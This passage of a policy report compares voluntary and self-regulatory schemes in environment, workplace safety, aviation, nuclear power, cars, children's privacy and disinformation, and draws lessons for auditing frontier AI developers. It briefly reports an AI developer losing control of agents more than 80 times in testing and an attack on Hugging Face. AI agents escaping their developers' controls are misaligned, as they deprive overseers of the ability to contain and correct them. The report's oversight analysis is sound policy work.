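The finding about threats also complicates the economic models described earlier, because reluctant companies may sign under threat without doing the work.

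### Performance Track and why it ended

Under Performance Track, the EPA offered lighter treatment to facilities that set goals beyond what the law required. According to *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014), applicants filled in a 29-page form, and EPA staff checked their legal records and helped them correct mistakes on the form, but did not visit the facilities before deciding. The agency accepted 783 of 1,044 applications (75%) and made only about 250 site visits in nearly nine years.

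On those visits, the EPA found problems that the paperwork had not shown. Of the 24 facilities it visited in 2003, 15 had environmental management systems below the programme's standard. The agency then began requiring independent audits of these systems, and such problems became less common.

Each facility also chose its own goals. The EPA asked for "significant" improvements without defining the word, and many facilities promised to use less energy or water or produce less waste, which can save a company money anyway. The agency's inspector general found that only two of 30 facilities had met all their goals after three years. The EPA replied that many of the goals were deliberately ambitious and that the facilities had met more than half of them. The EPA had never decided how much progress was enough, so nobody could tell from either figure whether the programme was working.

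Facilities received little in return. The EPA estimated in 2004 that the regulatory benefits would save a member about $1,350 a year on average. In the leniency model described earlier, the threat of losing those savings would motivate extra effort worth at most about $860 a year, even for a patient company facing a 20% chance of detection. Members ranked regulatory benefits last among twelve reasons for joining.

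The EPA could not deliver all the benefits by itself, because states carry out much of US environmental enforcement. By September 2006 only 15 states had agreed to make members a low priority for their own inspections. Others were reluctant, in part because the EPA judged state agencies partly by how many inspections they carried out.

Larger rewards would have created a different problem by reducing participation. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in the EPA's voluntary programmes, in which programmes that offered greater rewards attracted fewer participants. A regulator that offers a valuable exemption needs a demanding entry test to justify it, so fewer companies will think the test worth taking.

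Lisa Jackson, the new head of the EPA, ended the programme in 2009 after several years of criticism, saying it was "developed in a different era". An environmental group had identified 14 members that appeared to have broken federal environmental laws at least six times in three years. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) had found no measures that could show whether the programme achieved its intended results. National news reporters then asked whether members deserved their reputation. Some EPA staff also thought designing special benefits for so few facilities was a poor use of their time.

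### Whether volunteers were already safer

OSHA's main evidence for its programme was that members' injury rates averaged about 50% below those of their industries. But a site needed a low injury rate to join, so members would have looked safer than average even if the programme had no effect.

Chance makes this problem worse at small sites. Suppose an ordinary factory has 50 workers and averages two injuries a year. In about 41% of years it will have one injury or none by luck, averaging 0.67 in those years, two-thirds below normal. If a regulator admitted factories only after a lucky year, their injury rates would look excellent on entry and return to normal afterwards. Luck cannot explain a rate that stays low for many years, but the low rate could still come from good management that began before the site joined.

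A better test compares members with similar non-members, before and after the members join. GAO found that OSHA had never made this comparison. A consultant had surveyed members about the programme's effects, but only 46% replied. The EPA credited Performance Track with saving 2.87 billion gallons of water without finding out how much non-members had saved.

The inspector general compared some Performance Track members with their industries. Of 27 facilities with usable data on toxic releases, 22 released less than their industry average, and 22 of 35 did better than average on legal compliance. Members may therefore have been somewhat cleaner than their peers, but these figures do not show whether they were already cleaner before they joined.

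Coglianese and Nash also studied five Performance Track facilities alongside five similar ones that had never applied. Nine of the ten had reduced their toxic releases, so improvement was common among members and non-members alike. In these case studies and a larger survey, members differed most in their tendency to engage with government and community groups. Ten facilities are too few to measure the programme's effect, but the comparison suggests that willingness to join is a poor sign of unusually good performance.

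The research on the audit policy provides stronger evidence because it follows companies over time and compares those that disclosed violations with others. Even so, a new, more careful manager might lead a factory both to disclose more violations and to cut its pollution, and comparing past records would not reveal that change.

Random assignment can deal with this problem. California's workplace regulator chose some sites in dangerous industries for inspection at random, and Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared them with similar eligible sites that it did not choose. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. A regulator may give up such reductions when it exempts a site from inspection, though the loss is probably smaller at a site that is already very safe.

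A scheme can be useful even if it attracts companies that are already safer and does not make them any safer. If an inspection prevents, on average, two injuries at an ordinary site but only half an injury at a member site, moving 100 inspections from member sites to ordinary ones would prevent 150 more injuries. This works only if the regulator uses the time it saves to inspect riskier sites and the members stay safe.

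### Aviation's protection for people who report mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an air-traffic instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning those at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

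NASA removes the names and gives the reporter a dated receipt. If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have been found in violation in the previous five years. The scheme does not waive penalties for accidents or crimes.

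Many airlines have added their own programmes, in which the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union review each report together and agree on a remedy, such as more training. If the employee does not complete the remedy, the FAA can reopen the case.

The FAA gives up little in this exchange, because it would never have heard of many of these mistakes without the reports. The protection also goes to the person who knows what happened, so a pilot who makes a mistake has a personal reason to report it even if the airline might prefer to keep it quiet.

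No study has isolated how much reporting has improved safety. From February 2009 to January 2025, no US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person, but collision-warning equipment, aircraft and training also improved over the decades in which reporting spread. The number of reports does not measure danger, because it may rise when people make more mistakes or when they become more willing to report them. The best evidence that reporting helps is that it has led NASA to warn the FAA and airlines about specific hazards, such as confusing charts and runway markings, which they could then correct.

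Collecting warnings does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come dangerously close there 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

Leniency towards airlines has sometimes been harder to defend than leniency towards pilots. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted this as a voluntary disclosure, which normally protects an airline from a fine, although Southwest was still flying the aircraft. It made 1,451 more flights with them, and later inspections found cracks in six. After two FAA inspectors took the case to Congress, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine. The failure lay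 mainly with the supervisor, who did not enforce the disclosure programme's requirement that an airline stop a violation as soon as it discovers it.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The nuclear industry also learned that accidents can happen when companies do not share warnings. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and misled the operators, who recovered in time. The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had not learned from that incident when a similar valve stuck open there in March 1979, and part of the reactor core melted. US nuclear utilities founded INPO later that year.

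In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why nuclear operators cooperated. Another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them, so even the best operators had reason to worry about how the worst ones ran their plants. Operators also share the financial risk, because US law makes each of them contribute more than $150 million per reactor, at current rates, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers.

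About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and experienced employees of other utilities. They spend around two weeks watching people work and comparing what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps its reports confidential, but chief executives see one another's grades at an annual meeting, where those with poor results have to face their peers. The mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good grades.

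The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, provides the background threat. It has inspectors permanently stationed at every site and can fine an operator or close a plant. In Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure was not enough until the NRC used that power. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left.

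The NRC's main concession has been to make fewer rules of its own. In 1982 Congress told it to set requirements for training plant workers. The agency instead issued a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC adopted a regulation in 1993. Operators can still meet it through INPO accreditation, but the NRC now has a rule it can enforce if the industry standard fails.

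Safety improved a great deal after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which can indicate equipment faults or operator error, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. Rees's interviews and case histories show how peer pressure changed particular plants, but not how much of the national improvement INPO caused.

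Later evidence suggests that commercial incentives also helped. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors before and after utilities sold them to independent power companies, using unsold reactors as a control. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors produced more electricity. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops earning money, so its operator has a commercial reason to prevent some of the faults that worry safety inspectors.

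Neither peer inspection nor a strong regulator catches everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO's inspectors had not found the damage on their visits. The NRC had wanted the plant to inspect that area by the end of 2001 but had let the company wait until the following February.

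### What frontier AI has in common with these industries

Frontier developers face some of the shared risk that led nuclear operators to cooperate. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own test records and increased political pressure on the whole industry. There are also far fewer frontier developers than there were nuclear utilities in 1979, which should make it easier for them to inspect one another.

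But those utilities mostly had local monopolies, so one could reveal its methods to another without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same users, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn a lot about an unreleased model. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill noted a similar difficulty in 2011 when it recommended an INPO-style institute for offshore drilling, where companies also compete and guard their technology. An institute could protect secrets better by using permanent staff instead of engineers from rival companies, but it would lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that INPO gets from visiting engineers.

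AI developers also lack the financial ties that nuclear operators have to one another. No law makes Google pay if an OpenAI model causes a disaster, and no mutual insurer sets developers' premiums according to a shared inspection grade. Developers don't need an operating licence that a regulator could suspend. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market.

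A more basic problem is that AI has no good outcome measure. OSHA can count injuries, the EPA can measure toxic releases and the NRC can count unplanned shutdowns. These measures have flaws, but they let outsiders notice when a member falls behind. AI catastrophes are too rare to give a useful rate, and the number of smaller incidents a company finds depends on how carefully it looks. OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing could mean that its controls were worse than its rivals' or that it kept better records.

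Inspectors could still check specific practices, such as whether a test environment has an internet connection, but they would need experience to know which practices matter. The NRC took over a licensing system that dated from the 1950s, and its inspectors work at the plants every day. The AI Office's small evaluation unit has much less experience to draw on when deciding which companies it can safely inspect less. OSHA failed to remove weak members even though it had decades of inspection experience and could count deaths and injuries.

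An AI authority could adopt these fields' protections for reporting sooner than their exemptions from inspection, because reports would give it information it lacks. It could reduce fines for developers that report their own incidents. It could also protect engineers who report their own mistakes, and have their reports sent to a body that cannot punish them.

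## Industry codes accepted in place of rules in chemicals, cars, children's privacy and disinformation

OSHA and the EPA still held volunteers to their rules but changed how often they checked on them. Governments have sometimes gone further, accepting an industry's own code instead of writing a rule, or treating a company that follows the code as obeying the law. The US chemical industry, European carmakers, American children's websites and large online platforms have all worked under such codes.

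### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, partly because it expected stricter regulation, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The association required all its members to take part.

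The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no required level of pollution cuts. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

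King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic-release reports that US plants must file with the EPA, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

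Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not, and they then improved more slowly. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about two points for members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while falling behind its competitors.

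The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not sped up improvement than that the programme had slowed improvement down.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join Responsible Care. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, may persuade a company to join, but it gives the company no direct reason to clean up its plant in Louisiana. Changes in Louisiana that result from the New Jersey pressure can therefore show the effect of membership. The method fails if the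 pressure affects Louisiana in another way, such as by leading the company to move its dirtiest production there.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equalled three to four years of reductions. King and Lenox had suggested that this might happen because membership makes good and bad companies look alike, which relieves the bad ones of pressure from neighbours and campaigners.

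The exact size of the increase is uncertain. An earlier draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which used a smaller sample, found no average change in pollution per employee, and increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. None of these results suggests that the programme reduced pollution.

However, it may have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66. Even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year. Companies may have followed the parts of the code that also protected themselves, since an explosion destroys their own equipment and stops production, whereas neighbours bear most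 of the harm from routine pollution.

### What certification changed

In 2002 the association decided to make outside certification compulsory. Phillips, who managed the programme, said this was because performance had levelled off in some areas, outsiders were calling for independent oversight, and government rules had caught up with the code. In 1988, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond what the law required, but by 2002 only 25% did.

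Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. This let researchers compare members with other companies before and after independent auditing began. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

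Despite these results, certification may have had a modest effect that was hard to detect. But the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, so a company with unambitious goals could pass, as a developer can under the Illinois AI audit.

### The European carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars from about 185 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 grams by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. The carmakers wanted to avoid EU legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005), and the European Commission accepted their commitments in place of a law.

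Unlike the chemical code, this agreement set a numerical target and a deadline. In 2000 the EU set up a system to collect emissions data for every new car registered, so anyone could follow the industry's progress. The figures below are from the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010).

| Average emissions of new cars (g/km) | 2000 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
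|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European carmakers (target: 140 in 2008) | 170.4 | 161.8 | 160.8 | 158.1 | 153.4 | 146.2 |
| Japanese carmakers (target: 140 in 2009) | 180.9 | 170.9 | 162.5 | 160.6 | 154.7 | 143.6 |
| Korean carmakers (target: 140 in 2009) | 185.5 | 168.7 | 165.5 | 162.2 | 152.6 | 142.8 |

The European carmakers made about 70% of the promised cut and missed their target by 13.4 grams. Correcting for a change in the official test would reduce the gap by only about a gram. The Japanese and Korean carmakers came much closer in 2009, but the recession and government payments for scrapping old cars had by then pushed buyers towards smaller models.

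The target applied to the association's average, so no single company had promised to reach 140 grams. In 2009 Fiat's new cars averaged 130.1 grams and Daimler's 166.8. Daimler, which sold larger cars, could say it had never agreed to match Fiat, and Fiat had no way to make Daimler improve.

In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a binding law, and the EU adopted one in April 2009. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and 95 grams from 2020. Each manufacturer had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay a penalty for exceeding it. In 2015 a company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by five grams would have owed €235 million.

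### Whether the agreement delayed the law

The Commission appears to have delayed regulation. By 2004 the European carmakers needed to cut 5.5 grams a year to meet their promise, but had averaged about 2.2 since 2000. The Commission could see that they were likely to fail but waited until 2007 to announce a law. The binding target of 130 grams took full effect seven years after the voluntary deadline.

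Transport & Environment, a campaign group, argues in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that recognition of the agreement's failure inspired the binding targets. On this view, the agreement also helped to produce the law, because it gave the public a promise against which to judge the industry. According to its own text, the regulation builds on the monitoring system set up in 2000. Without several years of data, legislators would have found it harder to choose a fair target for each manufacturer.

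How long the delay lasted depends on what the EU would have done in 1998 without the agreement. A law would have needed the support of national governments, including those with large car industries, and might have failed or been weak. In the bargaining model described earlier, a regulator with little chance of passing a law is better off accepting a modest promise. That could justify the deal in 1998, but not the wait after 2004, when the data showed that the industry was far behind its target. The agreement probably delayed the eventual law by a few years but improved its design.

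### Children's privacy and the approved programmes

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get parents' consent before collecting personal information. Under the act's safe harbour, a private organisation can write its own privacy guidelines and ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to approve them. The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule, and the organisation must assess each member every year and discipline those that fall short. BBB National Programs, which runs one of the approved programmes, explains these requirements in *Foghorn Whistle Blows*.

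The law treats a company that follows an industry programme's approved guidelines as complying with the FTC's children's privacy rule. The programme supervises the company day to day, although the FTC can still act against a member that breaks the guidelines. This is much stronger protection than the EU offers signatories of its AI code, and it can save a company money. In 2016 New York's attorney general found outside trackers on children's sites run by four companies. Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart paid $835,000 between them, while Hasbro paid nothing because it belonged to an approved programme.

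The arrangement works only if the programmes do their checks, and at least two did not. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, told the public that it reviewed its clients every year, but the FTC found that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000. In 2017 it paid New York another $100,000 for failing to check children's sites properly for trackers.

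The FTC approved Aristotle International's COPPA safe harbor programme in 2012. In early 2021, FTC staff told Aristotle that they had concerns about its monitoring and might withdraw approval. Millar and Marshall (2021) report that Aristotle left on 1 June and that the FTC announced its removal on 4 August. An Aristotle representative denied intentionally ignoring the standards, according to MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program*. Aristotle was one of seven approved programmes and the first to be removed in two decades.

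Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, blamed "a clear conflict of interest" in a statement the FTC published. Websites and app developers pay the organisations that supervise them, so a strict organisation risks losing customers to a more lenient one.

Certified apps were not obviously safer than others. In 2018 Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 free children's apps and found that 57% may have been breaking the law. They also found many potential violations among apps certified by approved programmes.

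### The 2025 changes to the children's privacy rule

In April 2025 the FTC published amendments that took effect on 23 June. Operators of websites and apps had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but the approved programmes had earlier deadlines. The programmes must now:

- publish a list of the companies, websites and services they certify, and update it every six months
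- describe their business model in their annual report to the FTC, including any other services they sell
- give the FTC a copy of each consumer complaint about a member breaking the guidelines, and explain how they decide whom to discipline
- check members' security as well as their privacy practices
- report every three years on the technology and methods they use to assess members.

The public list now lets parents check a company's claim to belong to a programme. The games company Miniclip claimed to belong to BBB's programme until 2019, although the programme had ended its membership in 2015. The FTC also made explicit that it can revoke a programme's approval at any time if the programme does not meet the rule's requirements.

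The amendments leave the conflict of interest in place, because companies can still choose and pay their own supervisor. Comments on the draft show how this can affect a programme's priorities. kidSAFE, another approved programme, called the proposed security requirements "extremely cost and resource prohibitive for small businesses". The FTC replied in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) that kidSAFE had given no evidence. kidSAFE may know its members' budgets better than the FTC does, but it also earns its income from them. BBB's programme, by contrast, welcomed the change requiring it to check members' security.

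### The EU code on disinformation

Disinformation is harder to legislate against than car emissions, because much false content is legal and a government that bans it can end up censoring its critics. In April 2018 the European Commission therefore asked online platforms to write a code, and warned that it might regulate if the results were poor. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation that October. Its 21 commitments covered topics such as fake accounts, political advertising and researchers' access to data.

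The Commission had asked a group of media organisations, academics and fact-checkers for advice, and they complained that the code had no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement. The Commission's own review in 2020 reached a similar conclusion. It found that platforms had applied the code unevenly and that the Commission had to rely on their own reports.

A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Large platforms agreed to report every six months, with figures for individual countries. By then the EU had agreed on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create and allows fines of up to 6% of global turnover. The signatories intended their code to become part of that system.

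Twitter, now X, left the new code in May 2023. The Commission had criticised its first report under the code for lacking data. A pilot study published that September compared six platforms in Spain, Poland and Slovakia and found the highest proportion of disinformation on X. The study cannot show that leaving the code raised that proportion, because nobody had taken the same measurement before.

In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators recognised the code under the Digital Services Act, effective 1 July. Independent auditors must now check each year whether large platforms keep the commitments they signed, and the Commission can use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether they comply with the Act. As with the AI code, following it does not by itself prove that a company has obeyed the law.

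The platforms cut back their commitments before these audits began. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would withdraw from all the code's fact-checking commitments, which it considered unsuitable for its search engine and YouTube. Democracy Reporting International, a research group, calculated that the large platforms had dropped almost a third of the measures they signed up to in 2022. The timing suggests that platforms had been willing to sign some commitments only while nobody could hold them to account, though some of the cuts had other causes. Google, for example, was planning to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, which made its promises about them largely irrelevant.

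The Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, its first fine under the Act. It found that X had misled users with its paid "verified" badge, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. The code that Twitter had left also covered advertising archives and researchers' access, but the company could abandon those promises without penalty, unlike the legal duties that replaced them. The Commission was still investigating X's measures against disinformation when it imposed the fine.

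### Threats, measurement and sanctions

Andrew King has since said in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes stand out because they use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through outside inspectors. None of the four codes has combined a strong threat with good public measurement and regular sanctions.

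| Code | Background threat | Public measurement | Removing or penalising members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Possible new laws after Bhopal | Good for toxic releases, because federal law required plants to report them | Expulsion possible, but the association had not used it for non-compliance by 2000 |
| Carmakers' agreement | Weak until the Commission announced a law in 2007 | Good, with yearly figures for each association | None for individual companies |
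| Children's privacy programmes | Strong, because the law already applies | Poor; a public list of members only since 2025 | Programmes can discipline members, and the FTC can remove programmes |
| Disinformation code | Weak in 2018, much stronger under the Digital Services Act | Mostly the platforms' own reports, with audits since 2025 | None in the code; fines for breaking the Act |

The carmakers provide the best evidence that a credible threat of legislation matters. Their cars' average emissions fell by about 1.2 grams a year between 2004 and 2007, and by about 6 grams a year over the next two years, once a law was coming. The law was only one cause of the faster progress. Transport & Environment links some of the new fuel-saving models to it, but also to record oil prices and new car taxes, and the recession explains part of the fall in 2009.

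The children's privacy scheme was unreliable despite the strong threat of FTC action, because the certification programmes, rather than the FTC, reviewed the companies. A company whose programme skipped its annual review had little reason to fear the regulator. The FTC could have preserved the threat by testing a random sample of certified apps itself.

Measurement allowed outsiders to discover that the chemical and car industries were falling short, but it did not make companies improve. Tests can also measure the wrong thing. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that new cars' real emissions exceeded their official laboratory results by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. Official average emissions fell by 30% over that period, but by these estimates real emissions fell by only about 8%. Most of that gap opened after the EU replaced the voluntary agreement with a binding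 law, so results can be misleading under a binding law too if it relies on a weak test.

Industry bodies find it hard to sanction their members, because expelling one costs the body a fee and may embarrass the rest. An expelled company may also escape the code's requirements unless a law still applies to it. Such a law made it possible to fine X.

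## Who checks the promises and what a breach costs

Even when a law backs a code, no one can punish a breach until someone discovers it. Suppose an AI developer's safety framework promises two weeks of testing for cyberattack risks before each release. A rival launches a new model, so the developer stops testing after three days and releases its own. In its public report, the developer says only that it "completed its cyber evaluations".

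### How a breach might come to light

A developer can cut its tests short without readers of its report being able to tell. Company reports are often the only information outsiders get, and the company chooses the wording. These reports are more useful if a code requires them to include specific facts, such as the dates of each test, because a false date is easier to challenge than a vague statement.

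If an outside evaluator found that the model breaks into networks more easily than the report suggests, that would cast doubt on the developer's tests but would not show how long they lasted. Government testers have the same difficulty because they examine the model rather than the company's conduct. On 9 September 2026, a group of AI policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the confidential framework for the government's tests (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

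An auditor with access to the test logs could find the missing eleven days, and so could an employee. Employees may know about a breach long before any outsider asks, but they can lose a lot by speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. California now protects employees who report serious dangers, and the June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also has provisions on whistleblowers.

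Several weak sources can together provide a reasonable chance of detecting a breach. If company reports expose 5% of breaches, evaluators 10% and employees 10%, independently of one another, the combined chance is about 23%. In the leniency model described earlier, raising detection from 5% to 23% increases the cost a patient company will bear from 0.31L to 0.67L, where L is the value of the leniency. The gain is smaller if the sources all depend on the same records, because one false log could then hide a breach from all of them.

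### Auditors in Gujarat

An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a financial reason not to look too hard for failures. If it earns $1 million a year from the developer and expects to keep the work for five years, honestly reporting a serious failure could cost it $5 million. Other developers may also avoid an auditor known to be strict. The children's privacy programmes had the same conflict of interest.

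The best evidence on how to reduce this problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent their results to the regulator. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

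These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The research team randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

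- The team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

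The colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there, so the team could compare the two groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust and soot readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust and soot readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

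Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. False reporting fell sharply under the new system but did not disappear, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. When the team compared reports from the same firm, those for plants under the new system still showed higher pollution. Better incentives are therefore a more convincing explanation for the improvement than better auditors.

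Plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten.

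Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy payments helped. The reform did nothing about the roughly three in ten plants that submitted no audit each year, some of which disputed that they had to submit one.

### Lessons for AI audits

The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to use outside auditors, though no law requires them to. Their arrangements resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. The table also includes work at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, because it is the best-documented example of outside access to a frontier developer.

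| | Gujarat's new system | White House accord | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The company | Anthropic |
| Who pays | A central pool | Not specified, presumably the company | No fee, but Anthropic provides free use of its models |
| What the auditor examines | Pollution against legal limits | The company's own controls | Questions about risk, using records Anthropic agrees to share |
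| Who repeats the checks | Engineering colleges | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Who sees the results | The regulator and the plant | A committee of the company's board | The public, after Anthropic's redactions |

Desai (2026), who runs the AI audit firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, that the accord's audit clause does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An evaluator might assess controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave the main risks out of its assessment. Schellman would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the accord's text does leave these points undefined.

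Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, independent review of the auditors' work and, "where appropriate", accreditation. These measures would help, but Gujarat already had qualification rules and a threat of disqualification, and its auditors still filed false reports. Preventing companies from choosing their auditors or paying them directly would address the conflict of interest more directly. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public authority could assign evaluators from an approved list.

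Assigning evaluators at random would be harder with AI, because few organisations have the necessary expertise and many of those already work with developers. METR, for example, says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An authority might have only two or three evaluators without conflicts of interest to choose from, but it could still prevent a developer from dismissing one that reported bad news.

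Repeat checks should be easier to copy. If a second team reruns a random 20% of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, it has a 49% chance of rechecking at least one of three faked results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has also called for repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But rerunning tests cannot verify every judgement, because two honest experts can agree on a result and disagree about whether it makes a model too dangerous to release.

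Auditors in Gujarat compared their readings with limits set by law, whereas auditors under the accord and the Illinois law compare a company's conduct with its own policies. Better incentives could make an AI auditor more truthful without making those policies stricter.

The results also have to reach someone who can act on them. Gujarat's plants probably cut pollution because a regulator that could impose severe penalties was about to get better information. A board committee can order changes, but its members work for the company and may hesitate to delay a profitable model. Sending the full report to a public authority and a redacted version to the public would be closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

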